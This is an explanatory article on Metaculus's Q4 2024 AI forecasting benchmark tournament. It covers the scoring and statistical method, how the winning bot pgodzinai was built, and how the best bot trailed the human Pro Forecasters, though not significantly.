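# Metaculus's Q4 2024 AI forecasting benchmark and the gap between bots and Pro Forecasters

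## How the tournament compared bots with human forecasters

Metaculus is an online platform where users assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, it has gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions over twelve years. In July 2024 it opened the *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024), the first of four quarterly contests for bots, which are programs that use one or more language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to research a question and submit a probability without human help. The second contest covered the fourth quarter (Q4) of 2024, and Molly Hickman and Tom Liptay published their analysis of it, *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, on 19 February 2025. Their main result was that the best bot scored -8.9 on average against ten paid human forecasters,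 where 0 is a tie, but the gap was not statistically significant.

### The questions and the two sides

In Q4, 44 bots competed for $30,000 on 402 questions. Metaculus gave 280 of these only to the bots and the other 122 to both the bots and ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it pays to forecast. According to its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, Metaculus picks Pros who have an excellent track record and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus says the median Pro on its 2026 roster has forecast on more than 900 resolved questions, and every Pro on it ranks in roughly the top 0.1% of the site's forecasters. That roster may differ from the ten Q4 Pros, but it gives an idea of the standard.

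The human benchmark on each question was the median of the ten Pros' probabilities. A median reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so it is probably harder to beat than a typical Pro.

Every Q4 question had a Yes or No answer. Metaculus converted questions about quantities by asking about thresholds, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. It did this to test how well the bots reasoned, not how well they handled the site's complicated interface for submitting full probability distributions. As a result, many questions came in closely related groups, which matters for the scoring.

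Neither side could see the other's forecasts while a question was open. Metaculus also tried to avoid questions with a close match on a prediction market or another forecasting site, since a bot could do well on those by copying. However, some of the bots' questions were copies of those in Metaculus' *Q4 2024 Quarterly Cup* (2024), a 49-question contest open to everyone. Under the design from the previous quarter, bots had to answer such copies before the site revealed the crowd's forecast.

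All the questions were about events that had not happened yet. Many earlier studies had tested language models on questions with known answers, which may appear in a newer model's training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced a separate benchmark called ForecastBench, gives the example of a study by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, before the training cutoffs of the latest models at the time. Search tools can also leak answers, because a search engine may misdate an article and show a bot a report of the outcome it is meant to forecast. In *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus raises both problems with several papers that reported that language models matched top human forecasters. Live questions avoid both problems, but the results take time to arrive and the number of questions is fairly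 small.

Hickman and Liptay do not report how long the bots or the Pros had to answer each Q4 question. The Q4 limit cannot be inferred from neighbouring quarters, because bots had 24 hours per question in Q3 2024 and one hour in Q1 2025. Metaculus scored only the forecast standing at a single fixed moment, a method it calls spot scoring.

### The scores

All the scores are based on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who forecasts an 80% chance of an event scores ln 0.8, or -0.22, if it happens. If it doesn't, the forecast gave a 20% chance to the actual outcome, so the score is ln 0.2, or -1.61.

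Metaculus uses a logarithm so that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a fair die will land on six, where the honest forecast is about 17%. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, the honest forecast would average 0.72 and a forecast of 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast averages higher, at -0.45 compared with -0.54. The log score also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

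Metaculus derives three scores from this, and the Q4 analysis uses each for a different job.

The *baseline score* compares a forecast with a coin flip. On a Yes/No question it equals 100 × (1 + log2 p), where p is again the probability given to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. An 80% forecast scores 68 if right and -132 if wrong. Baseline scores depend heavily on the questions. When an event really has a 50% chance, even a perfect forecaster can expect no more than 0.

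The *peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between that forecaster's log score and the others' log scores. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a positive average means the forecaster did better than the field. A hard question lowers everyone's log scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To award prizes, Metaculus adds up each bot's peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, and divides the money in proportion to the square of each bot's total.

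The *head-to-head score* is a peer score with only two participants, the bot team and the Pros. (The "team" can be a single bot, as it was in Q4.) If "bot" and "Pro" stand for the probabilities that the two sides gave to Yes, the score is

100 × ln(bot / Pro) if the answer is Yes, and

100 × ln((1 − bot) / (1 − Pro)) if the answer is No.

In a hypothetical example, a bot gives a 60% probability that a bridge will reopen by the end of the year, and the Pro median is 80%. If the bridge reopens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.80), or -28.8. If it stays shut, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.40/0.20), or +69.3. The Pros were more confident that the bridge would reopen, so their loss to the bot if it stays shut is larger than their gain if it reopens.

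Neither result shows who had the better forecast. If the true chance was 80%, as the Pros thought, the bot would still come out ahead one time in five, and by a wide margin, though its average score over many such questions would be about -9. Because a single head-to-head score is mostly luck, nearly all of the remaining method deals with averaging scores and judging how far to trust the average.

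### Question weights

Metaculus described the rest of its method in a September 2024 post, while the Q3 tournament was still running. It had already seen part of the Q3 results, so it committed to the method a little late for that quarter. For Q4, it had settled the general method before the first question opened.

Much of the post deals with questions whose outcomes are correlated. Metaculus had asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before 2025. Many of the answers would be Yes if the strain spread, and most would be No if it was contained. A forecaster who correctly predicted whether it would spread would get 15 good scores for what is partly one insight. Treating the questions as independent would overstate how much had been learned about that forecaster's skill, but counting them as one would discard information about the individual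 countries.

Metaculus's answer is to give each question a weight. An unrelated question has a weight of 1. A question that Metaculus repeats later gets 1/2, then 1/3 the third time, and so on. For a group of N logically related questions, such as a set of thresholds for the same quantity, each question gets

weight = log2(N + 1) / (N + 1).

In a group of three related questions, each gets a weight of log2(4)/4, or 0.5, so the group counts for 1.5 questions. A group of six counts for about 2.4, and a group of 64, such as one question for each team in a basketball championship, counts for about 6. The formula is a rule of thumb, and it gives a slightly odd result for the smallest groups, since two related questions together count for 1.06, hardly more than one unrelated question. Where questions were similar but not logically linked, like the approval ratings of two rival candidates, Metaculus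 used its own judgement, and it acknowledges that reasonable people would choose different weights.

Weighting the questions can change the rankings a lot. On the leaderboard of 22 September 2024, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 13th without weights and 6th with them, largely because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th when weights were applied, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

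Weights are also why Hickman and Liptay report that the match against the Pros covered 96 questions, although the two sides shared 122. The 96 is the sum of the questions' weights. For instance, 70 questions with a weight of 1 and 52 with a weight of 0.5 would add up to 96.

### How sure the average is

To compare the bots with the Pros, Metaculus takes the weighted average of their head-to-head scores and runs a weighted t-test on it. The test measures how surprising the observed average would be if the two groups were equally skilled, which would make the true average 0.

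The standard error estimates how much the average score would typically differ from its true value because of chance in which questions were asked and how they resolved. Metaculus calculates it by dividing the weighted standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the summed weights. So 122 questions with a total weight of 96 count as 96 observations, which makes the standard error larger than it would be if every weight were 1. Dividing the average by the standard error gives the t statistic.

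The test's cut-off for t depends on the "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread. Metaculus sets the degrees of freedom to the sum of the weights minus one, which is 95 in Q4. This gives a cut-off of about 1.99, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.99 standard errors below the average to 1.99 above it.

If Metaculus could rerun the tournament many times with fresh questions of the same kind and calculate this interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. When an interval includes 0, the data don't rule out a tie at the usual 5% level, but they don't show that there was one either. A tournament with ten questions would almost always produce an interval that includes 0, however good the Pros were.

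The Q4 interval extended 9.9 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a standard deviation of about 49 points on individual questions. Differences in skill of 5 or 10 points are small compared with that variation. Halving the interval would require about four times as many questions, or nearly 400 at full weight.

The question weights also affect whether the Pros' lead of 8.9 points counts as statistically significant. If all 122 questions had counted at full weight, with the same average and spread, the margin of error would have fallen from 9.9 points to about 8.8, just below the lead. This is only a rough check, because removing the weights would also have changed the average and spread, but it suggests that the Q4 result was close to the threshold for significance.

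A t-test assumes independent observations, a roughly normal distribution and no serious outliers. Head-to-head scores are fairly symmetric but have fat tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Metaculus therefore checked the t-test against bootstrapping, which doesn't assume normality. It drew thousands of artificial tournaments from the real scores, with higher-weighted questions more likely to be picked, and measured how much the average varied. The two methods mostly agreed. For one bot in September 2024, the t-test gave an interval from -14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave one from -8 to 20. Metaculus kept the t-test because it was more cautious in practice, especially for bots with only a handful of scores, although Metaculus had expected the opposite.

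### One comparison instead of forty-four

Metaculus decided against running the test on every bot to see whether any beat the Pros, because of the multiple-comparisons problem. If all 44 bots were exactly as good as the Pros, about one would still look significantly better by chance. Metaculus illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads five times in a row. For one coin, this is decent evidence of bias, since a fair coin does it only once in 32 tries. But among 100 fair coins tossed five times each, about three should do it.

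On 22 September 2024, about two weeks before the first tournament ended, the bot with the best head-to-head score against the Pros ranked only 40th against other bots. It had given a 1% chance to a music award outcome that happened, but the Pros had not received that question, so the mistake didn't count in the head-to-head table. Metaculus reported in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* that by the end of the quarter the Pros were ahead of all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions.

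So Metaculus picks its bot team first, on questions that the Pros never see, and tests it afterwards. In Q4 the procedure went like this:

1. Work out each bot's weighted average peer score on the bot-only questions, with a 95% confidence interval, and rank the bots by the lower end of the interval.
2. Take the top ten.
3. Compute the median forecast of the top bot alone, then of the top two, and so on up to all ten. Keep the team size whose median has the best weighted baseline score, still on the bot-only questions.
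4. Compare that team's median with the Pro median on the shared questions, once, with the weighted t-test.

Ranking by the lower end of the interval favours bots that have done well over many questions. In Q4, a bot that averaged 6.8 over a total weight of 82.5 ranked below one that averaged 3.6 over 224.6. The ranking proposed in the September post was slightly different, using the t statistic divided by its cut-off, but Metaculus had already switched to the lower end for its Q3 analysis. Going by the published intervals, both rules put the same bot first in Q4.

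The third step tests whether a team of bots forecasts better than its best member. A larger team helps when the leading bots are about equally good, because their errors partly cancel, but if one bot is far ahead, adding the others makes the forecast worse. Baseline scores are sensitive to hard questions, but they can still be used to compare candidate teams because every team faces the same questions.

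A lucky bot can still get through the first three steps, but its luck on the bot-only questions doesn't help it in the fourth, because the shared questions are new and play no part in the selection. Metaculus also published head-to-head results for individual bots in Q4, but warned against putting much weight on them.

Metaculus chose somewhat harder and more uncertain questions for comparing the bots with the Pros than for selecting the bots. The best bot on the easier questions may therefore not be the best on the harder ones.

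## The highest-ranked bots and how they were built

The bot pgodzinai came first by a wide margin when Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros never saw. Its average peer score was 13.2, where 0 is the average for the field. The table lists the six highest-ranked bots, ordered by the lower end of their 95% intervals, and the prizes Metaculus announced for the top five of the whole tournament.

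| Bot | Average peer score | 95% interval | Total weight of questions answered | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pgodzinai | 13.2 | 8.3 to 18.1 | 237.6 | 1st, $9,658 |
| annabot | 7.9 | 4.7 to 11.1 | 201.6 | outside the top five |
| histerio | 7.9 | 3.5 to 12.2 | 237.6 | 5th, $3,312 |
| MWG | 8.8 | 3.3 to 14.4 | 212.9 | 2nd, $4,477 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 7.6 | 3.3 to 11.8 | 237.6 | 3rd, $3,930 |
| manticAI | 7.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 222.9 | 4th, $3,410 |

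The prize order is different because prizes depend on the sum of a bot's peer scores. annabot and histerio had the same average, but annabot ranked higher because its scores varied less, which gave it a narrower interval. However, annabot skipped about 15% of the questions by weight, which lowered its sum. Multiplying each average by the weight answered gives annabot about 1,590 points, manticAI 1,670, GreeneiBot2 1,810, and MWG and histerio about 1,875 each. This difference is enough to drop annabot to sixth, but it doesn't explain why histerio finished fifth. histerio presumably did worse than its rivals on the 122 questions shared with the Pros, which also counted towards the prizes.

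Metaculus calculated that its "community prediction" would have come second, behind pgodzinai. The community prediction is a median of participants' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

### How the selection produced a team of one

On the bot-only questions, pgodzinai alone had a better baseline score than any team of two to ten bots. It scored 29.04, about what a forecaster would get by giving the actual outcome a 61% chance on every question. Adding annabot lowered the score to 28.43, and adding histerio lowered it to 25.12. Larger teams scored between 25.03 and 26.90, with 26.27 for all ten.

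The big drop from two bots to three is probably due to how medians work. The median of two forecasts is their average, so pgodzinai's forecast always counted for half. With three bots, the median is the middle forecast, so pgodzinai's exact number doesn't matter when it is the highest or lowest.

A single bot, pgodzinai, represented the bots against the Pros because it scored 0.61 points higher than the two-bot team. Metaculus published no margin of error for that lead, and its rule picks the highest-scoring team however small the lead is. In Q3 the same rule had picked a team of nine bots, though Metaculus later found a calculation error and said the team should have had ten. Metaculus attributes the smaller Q4 team to pgodzinai's lead over the other top bots, whereas the top Q3 bots had been about equally good.

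### How clear pgodzinai's lead was

There is very strong evidence that pgodzinai was better than the average bot. The p-value for that comparison was below 0.0000005, and it stays below 0.00003 when multiplied by 44 to correct for picking the best of 44 bots.

Metaculus suggested that pgodzinai was "significantly better than other bots" because, among bots that had answered more than half the questions, only MWG had an average inside pgodzinai's interval. This treats the other bots' averages as exact, but they also have wide intervals, and pgodzinai's interval overlaps with those of all five bots below it in the table.

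Two bots' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the scores were independent, the margin of error on their difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For pgodzinai and annabot this is √(4.9² + 3.2²), or about 5.9 points, which is more than the 5.3 points separating them, so pgodzinai's lead would not be significant. By the same calculation, its leads over histerio, MWG, GreeneiBot2 and manticAI also fall short of significance.

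The scores aren't independent, though, because the bots answered mostly the same questions. A paired test would take the difference between two bots' scores on each question and average those differences. If both bots tended to do well and badly on the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and pgodzinai's lead might well be significant. Metaculus didn't report a paired test between bots, so the published numbers don't establish that pgodzinai was the best bot in Q4, though it probably was.

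### How pgodzinai worked

Phil Godzin, a software engineer, built pgodzinai in 15 to 40 hours. He kept the code private but let Metaculus describe the method, which had five steps:

1. **Grouping.** A language model sorted related questions into groups, and the bot forecast each group together so that its answers would be consistent.
2. **Research.** The bot used two services. It sent Perplexity, an AI search engine, a prompt of several paragraphs with separate advice for contests, market prices and diseases. From AskNews, a news search service, it fetched as many recent and older articles as it could, and a language model summarized the relevant ones.
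3. **Prompting.** The forecasting prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), listed some forecasting principles and explained the scoring, with a warning that 0.5% and 5% are very different forecasts. It also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past and that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.
4. **Repetition.** The bot ran the same prompt three times on OpenAI's GPT-4o and five times on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
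5. **Averaging.** It dropped the two most extreme of the eight forecasts and averaged the other six.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the eight runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%. Their average is 26%, pulled up by the 70% forecast. Metaculus's description of the "most extreme" forecasts could mean the highest and lowest or the two furthest from the middle. Under the first reading, the bot drops 12% and 70% and submits 21%. Under the second, it drops 30% and 70% and submits 18%. The median would be 20%, but it depends only on the two middle forecasts, while Godzin's method uses six.

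### Why consistent answers mattered

Godzin suspected that much of his success came from the first step. Many Q4 questions came from multiple-choice questions that Metaculus had split into one Yes/No question per option, so the probabilities for the options should have added up to 100%. In a set of thresholds, such as whether Joe Biden would sign more than two executive orders, more than three, or more than four, each probability should have been no higher than the one before.

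Bots had been bad at this in Q3, when their probabilities for a set of options often added up to more than 150%. Metaculus also tested them that quarter with sets of three questions. One set asked about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024:

- A: will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- B: will it be more than $2 trillion?
- C: will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

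A happens exactly when either B or C does, and B and C can't both happen, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of A. In the Q3 bot team's median forecasts, the probabilities of B and C added up to 1.24 times that of A on average. If the team gave A a 50% chance, B and C would typically total 62%. Most individual bots did considerably worse. The ratio for the Pros' median forecasts was 1.02. Every individual Pro was consistent, but medians taken separately on each question don't have to add up even when each forecaster's probabilities do.

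Inconsistent answers lower a bot's score. Suppose a group of four questions covers four equally likely options, exactly one of which will happen. A consistent bot gives each option 25%. A bot that gives each 37.5%, for a total of 150%, scores better on the option that happens but worse on the other three, and averages about 3.5 points per question less than the consistent bot. pgodzinai led most of its closest rivals by 5 to 6 points, so better consistency could account for a good part of that lead on a set of questions with many such groups.

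Godzin expected to lose this advantage in Q1 2025, when Metaculus began asking numeric and multiple-choice questions directly, in a format that forces the answers to be consistent. His bot dropped out of the top three prizes that quarter, but it came second on the Yes/No questions alone, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025). Metaculus was no longer splitting other kinds of question into Yes/No ones, so this result suggests that the rest of his method was good too. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* again ranks pgodzinai second among the bots eligible for prizes. A bot that had only been lucky in Q4 probably wouldn't have kept placing this well.

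### The template bots

Metaculus also entered four template bots, which were identical except for the language model. Their simple design used news from AskNews and a single prompt. In a very similar prompt published for the next quarter, Metaculus told the model that it was a professional forecaster at a job interview. Metaculus asked it to note how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way the question could resolve No and one way it could resolve Yes, and reminded it that the world usually changes slowly.

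These are the template bots' average peer scores on all the Q4 questions, including those shared with the Pros:

| Model | Released | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 6.6 | 1 to 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 3.6 | -1.9 to 9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.3 | -3.6 to 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | June 2024 | -9.9 | -17.6 to -2.2 |

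Metaculus concluded that newer models are more accurate. The two autumn models did beat the two older ones, but within each pair the older model scored higher, with o1-preview beating the October Sonnet and GPT-4o beating the June Sonnet. The top two switch places on the bot-only questions, where the October Sonnet averaged 6.2 and o1-preview 4.6.

The best evidence for Metaculus's conclusion is the comparison between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the same prompt, and the newer one scored 13.5 points higher, with intervals that don't quite overlap. However, the newer version, from October, answered fewer of the questions, probably because it came out after the quarter had begun. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's models. o1-preview scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-4o, with a margin of error of about 7.4 if the scores are treated as independent, though Metaculus wrote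 that it had "soundly" beaten GPT-4o.

The Q3 results are consistent with the Sonnet comparison. A template bot running GPT-3.5, a much older model, finished last of 55 bots that quarter and did worse than if it had answered 50% every time. But newer models don't always forecast better. On a later Metaculus leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the top language models, while OpenAI's o3 from 2025 still ranks above the newer GPT-5.5.

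Bot scores in Q4 clearly depended on more than the choice of model. Godzin didn't use o1-preview, the model behind the best template bot. His bot still averaged 13.2 on the bot-only questions, more than twice the score of the template bot running the October Sonnet, the model that supplied five of his eight forecasts. The difference must come largely from his scaffolding (the prompts, search tools and aggregation steps built around the models), though combining two different models may also have helped.

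### What the successful bots had in common

Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots with positive peer scores, and 13 replied. About three quarters of their bots prompted a language model for a forecast several times and took the mean or median. Only one used a fine-tuned model, which is given extra training for a particular task. The bots used 1.8 different language models on average, and half made fewer than 20 calls to a model. Three looked up related forecasts on Metaculus or prediction markets. Only one maker had left their bot unchanged since Q3.

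Most of the 13 worked alone, and the largest team had four people. Four makers had spent less than 15 hours on their bot, including one who spent less than eight, so a couple of days' work was evidently enough to beat the average bot. Six had spent more than 80 hours, and two of those had spent more than a month of full-time work.

The survey can't show which of these choices helped, because Metaculus didn't report the same information for the unsuccessful bots. If three quarters of those bots also averaged repeated forecasts, then averaging doesn't explain which bots succeeded, but if hardly any did, it may have been important. The lack of fine-tuned models among the winners isn't evidence against fine-tuning either, since perhaps almost nobody tried it.

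Later surveys haven't settled whether averaging several forecasts improves a bot's score. In Q2 2025, Metaculus compared 19 prize winners and found that those who averaged several forecasts scored significantly higher. In spring 2026, it also included some bots that hadn't won prizes and found a weak association in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. None of the 33 features it tested that season had a statistically significant link with performance after correction for the number of tests. The respondents were also self-selected, and according to *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the results cover only 48 of the 180 scored bots.

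### Models and scaffolding since 2024

The simple template bots stayed near the top for two more quarters. One running OpenAI's o1 placed first among 45 bots in Q1 2025, and one running o3 placed second among 96 in Q2. Metaculus concluded both times that the underlying model mattered more than the scaffolding. But most competitors had avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost, so the template bots were often competing against weaker models.

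A hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot was already an exception in Q1 2025. It used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and came eighth with an average score of 5.5, while the GPT-4o template bot came second to last with -5.5. The intervals around the two scores didn't overlap. Most of the other prize winners whose bots could be matched with a template bot gained much less from their scaffolding, or nothing noticeable.

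*FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) concludes from the replies of 39 bot makers in the autumn 2025 tournament that scaffolding made more of a difference once most competitors were using the best models. Metaculus (2026) reports that the top five scaffolded bots that season beat a template bot by 5 to 11 points per question. It estimates that template bots gain about 0.9 points a month from better models, which would make good scaffolding worth roughly nine months of progress. At that rate, the lead of 5 to 11 points corresponds to about six months to a year.

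In spring 2026, the best template bot finished 18th of 173, and for the first time Metaculus had no bot of its own in the top ten. Scaffolding may not fully explain this, because Metaculus left its template bots unchanged throughout the season, while other makers could switch to newer models. The best template bot ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed survey respondents used the newer GPT-5.4. pgodzinai's average peer score of 13.5 (interval 9.4 to 17.6) was almost the same as in Q4 2024, but peer scores depend on the competition, and this time it came seventh.

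## How far the best bot trailed the Pros

On the questions both sides answered, pgodzinai scored an average of -8.9 against the Pro median, with a 95% confidence interval from -18.8 to 1. Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.079, which means that if the two sides were equally skilled, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The Pros' lead fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

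### The size of the gap

A head-to-head score is a logarithm, so exponentiating the average gives a ratio of probabilities. exp(-0.089) is about 0.91, so pgodzinai gave the actual outcome about 9% less probability than the Pros did, as a geometric average. The gap would be about the same if the Pros had given the actual outcome 80% on every question and the bot had given it 73%. The ends of the interval correspond to 17% less probability than the Pros and 1% more.

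Metaculus illustrates the gap with a hypothetical tournament in which every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always predicts 50%, while a rival picks either 30% or 70% at random. Half the time the rival leans toward the actual outcome and gains 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 33.6 points. The other half, it loses 51.1 points. The average is -8.7, close to pgodzinai's score. If the events have a 10% chance instead, a rival who picks 1.9% or 27% at random does about as badly.

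Both examples assume an opponent who forecasts the true chances exactly, but the Pros made errors. pgodzinai's score leaves out those errors, so its forecasts were probably further from the true chances than the examples suggest.

### Why the result doesn't show a tie

The Pros led the best bot by an average of 8.9 points in Q4, which is the best single estimate of the true gap. The scores are also compatible with a true gap of 0, but they fit a gap of 17.8 about equally well, because both are 8.9 points from the average.

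The tournament was also too small to detect a gap of this size reliably. With a standard error of about 5 points, a true Pro lead of 8.9 would produce a significant result only about 42% of the time. To raise that to 80%, Metaculus would have needed questions with a total weight of about 240. These are rough calculations from the published interval.

Two readers complained that Metaculus's summary made this easy to miss. Metaculus opened it by saying that the Pros were better than the top bot "but not with statistical significance". One reader, MaxRa, suggested leading with the size of the difference, since significance depends on the number of questions. The other skimmed the sentence, concluded that bots were almost as good as the Pros, and realized only on a slower reading that it didn't mean that. This reader pointed out that someone could have reported the same thing after a study with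 a single question.

Hickman accepted the point about effect size. She called -8.9 "pretty impressive" for a bot but repeated that it wasn't statistically significant. The second reader had also asked how bots compared with ordinary forecasters, and she said several were certainly better than the median Metaculus forecaster. She added that the bot team was less accurate than the community prediction, though that difference wasn't significant either. pgodzinai beat the community prediction on the tournament leaderboard, so she was presumably using different questions or a different score.

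When its spring 2026 tournament also ended without a significant gap, Metaculus was more careful, writing that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

### One-sided and two-sided tests

The p-value of 0.079 comes from a two-sided test, which treats a large lead for either side as evidence against equal skill. A one-sided test looks for a lead in only one direction, which the analyst should choose in advance. The t distribution is symmetric, so when the lead is in the chosen direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one:

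0.079 / 2 ≈ 0.04

By that test, the Pros' Q4 lead would have been significant at the 5% level.

Metaculus chose the two-sided test before it knew the results, in its September 2024 methods post, *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*. The same post predicted that the Pros would win in Q3, so Metaculus could have defended a one-sided test if it had committed to one then. Switching after seeing who was ahead would halve the p-value without justification, so the two-sided value of 0.079 is the right figure for Q4.

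In Q1 2025, however, Metaculus based its headline on a one-sided test. The result was significant either way, with a p-value of 0.0007 one-sided and 0.0014 two-sided. But Metaculus later listed the two-sided p-value of 0.079 from Q4 beside one-sided values from the first half of 2025, which makes the Q4 evidence look a little weaker than it was.

Nothing about the forecasts changes between 0.079 and 0.04. On either figure, the Q4 match is moderate evidence that the Pros were better.

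### The most lopsided questions

These are the five questions on which pgodzinai did worst against the Pros, followed by the five on which it did best:

| Event | pgodzinai | Pro median | Happened? | Head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami's lowest December temperature is never below Anchorage's highest | 12% | 86% | Yes | -196.9 |
| Virginia Beach home prices rise at least 4% in the year to November | 20% | 75% | Yes | -132.2 |
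| Donald Trump's net favourability is above -4 on 27 December | 21% | 75% | Yes | -127.3 |
| New Zealand reports fewer than 275 whooping cough cases for weeks 51 and 52 | 23% | 78.5% | Yes | -122.7 |
| New Delhi has "Hazardous" air for at least a third of the last two weeks of December | 20% | 60% | Yes | -109.9 |
| A dairy recall tracker shows more than one recall for December | 20% | 62% | No | 74.4 |
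| At least one of two Andrea Bocelli concerts in New York sells out | 36% | 75% | No | 94.0 |
| Nvidia has the world's largest market value at the end of 2024 | 3% | 72% | No | 124.3 |
| Another of Trump's announced Cabinet picks drops out before 1 January | 20% | 80% | No | 138.6 |
| Alabama has at least 2 million residents living in drought on 31 December | 37% | 91% | No | 194.6 |

pgodzinai lost the most points on the Miami question, and Metaculus doesn't explain the bot's forecast of 12%. The original question asked whether one temperature would "never be lower" than another, which is easy to read backwards, so the bot may have misunderstood it.

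On the Nvidia question, pgodzinai beat the Pros with a bad forecast. Its comments put the company's market value at $1.2 trillion, when it was $3.6 trillion. At the lower figure, Nvidia looked very unlikely to finish the year as the world's most valuable company, and the bot gave that a 3% chance. The Pros had the right figure and said 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124.3 points. If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have lost 318 points, by far its worst result of the quarter. If the true chance was 72%, a forecast of 3% would have lost 194 points on average.

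Metaculus found it interesting that the five questions where pgodzinai did worst against the Pros all resolved Yes, and the five where it did best all resolved No. On all ten, the Pros rated the event likely and the bot rated it unlikely, so the bot scored worse than the Pros when the event happened and better when it didn't.

Metaculus also calculated how unlucky pgodzinai would have been if its five worst forecasts had given the correct probabilities. If the events were independent and had chances of 12%, 20%, 21%, 23% and 20%, all five would happen about one time in 4,300.

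This is much weaker evidence against the bot than it sounds, because Metaculus picked the five questions after seeing the outcomes. Even an excellent forecaster will miss badly on a few of 122 questions, and multiplying together the chances from only those misses always gives a tiny number. On the five questions where the Pros did worst against the bot, they gave the actual outcomes chances of 38%, 25%, 28%, 20% and 9%, which multiply to about one in 2,100, but this doesn't show that they were bad forecasters.

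pgodzinai's largest losses and wins against the Pros nearly cancel out. Its five worst scores add up to -689 and its five best to +626, for a net loss of 63 points. Its average score of -8.9 over a total question weight of 96 amounts to a loss of about 854 points. Metaculus doesn't list the weights of these ten questions, but if they all counted fully, they would account for less than a tenth of that loss. Most of the Pros' lead probably came from smaller advantages on many other questions.

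### Calibration and discrimination

Metaculus looked separately at calibration and discrimination to find out what those advantages were. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on those that resolved No.

A forecaster can be well calibrated with no discrimination. About a third of the shared questions resolved Yes, so someone who answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their discrimination would have been 0 because they gave the same forecast whether or not the event was going to happen.

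Metaculus found that both sides were well calibrated. It sorted each side's forecasts from lowest to highest, split them into fifths and checked how often the events in each fifth happened. This check is fairly crude because each fifth contains only about 24 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts in one fifth averaged 76% could easily see anywhere from about 62% to 90% of those events happen. Metaculus could therefore have spotted severe overconfidence or underconfidence, but not a modest amount.

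The Pros were much better than pgodzinai at discriminating between questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. Their forecasts averaged 44 percentage points higher on the Yes questions than on the No questions, compared with a difference of only 26 points for pgodzinai. The bot's forecasts on the Yes questions were spread almost evenly across the whole range and averaged 50%, so its average on the No questions was about 24%.

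For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, discrimination equals the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. If the Pros and pgodzinai were both close to perfectly calibrated, the Pros' forecasts explained roughly 44% of the variance and pgodzinai's roughly 26%.

The Pros also made bolder forecasts:

| | pgodzinai | Pro median |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the lowest fifth of forecasts | 7% | 2% |
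| Average of the highest fifth of forecasts | 76% | 87% |

Small differences in probability add up. A forecast of 2% scores 5.2 points higher than one of 7% if the event doesn't happen, and a forecast of 87% scores 13.5 points higher than one of 76% if it does.

pgodzinai couldn't have closed the gap just by being bolder. If the events it puts at 76% really happen 76% of the time, raising those forecasts to 87% would cost it about 4.4 points per question on average, because the occasional misses would hurt more than the extra confidence helped. To make bolder forecasts and stay calibrated, it would have to know more about which events were going to happen.

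Metaculus found no obvious theme in pgodzinai's misses and judged that the bot's written explanations mostly covered the right factors and were well reasoned. It thought the Pros were generally better at finding information. The Nvidia error supports this view, but Metaculus describes the view as a subjective impression and does not say how many bad forecasts came from wrong facts.

Similarly, Metaculus observed that its own bots' errors in Q3 came largely from inaccurate information, not poor reasoning. One bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would cease to be the Democratic candidate for vice president by 1 October, because its news search hadn't returned the fact that he was already the candidate. Those were simple template bots with a single news source, though, and pgodzinai used two.

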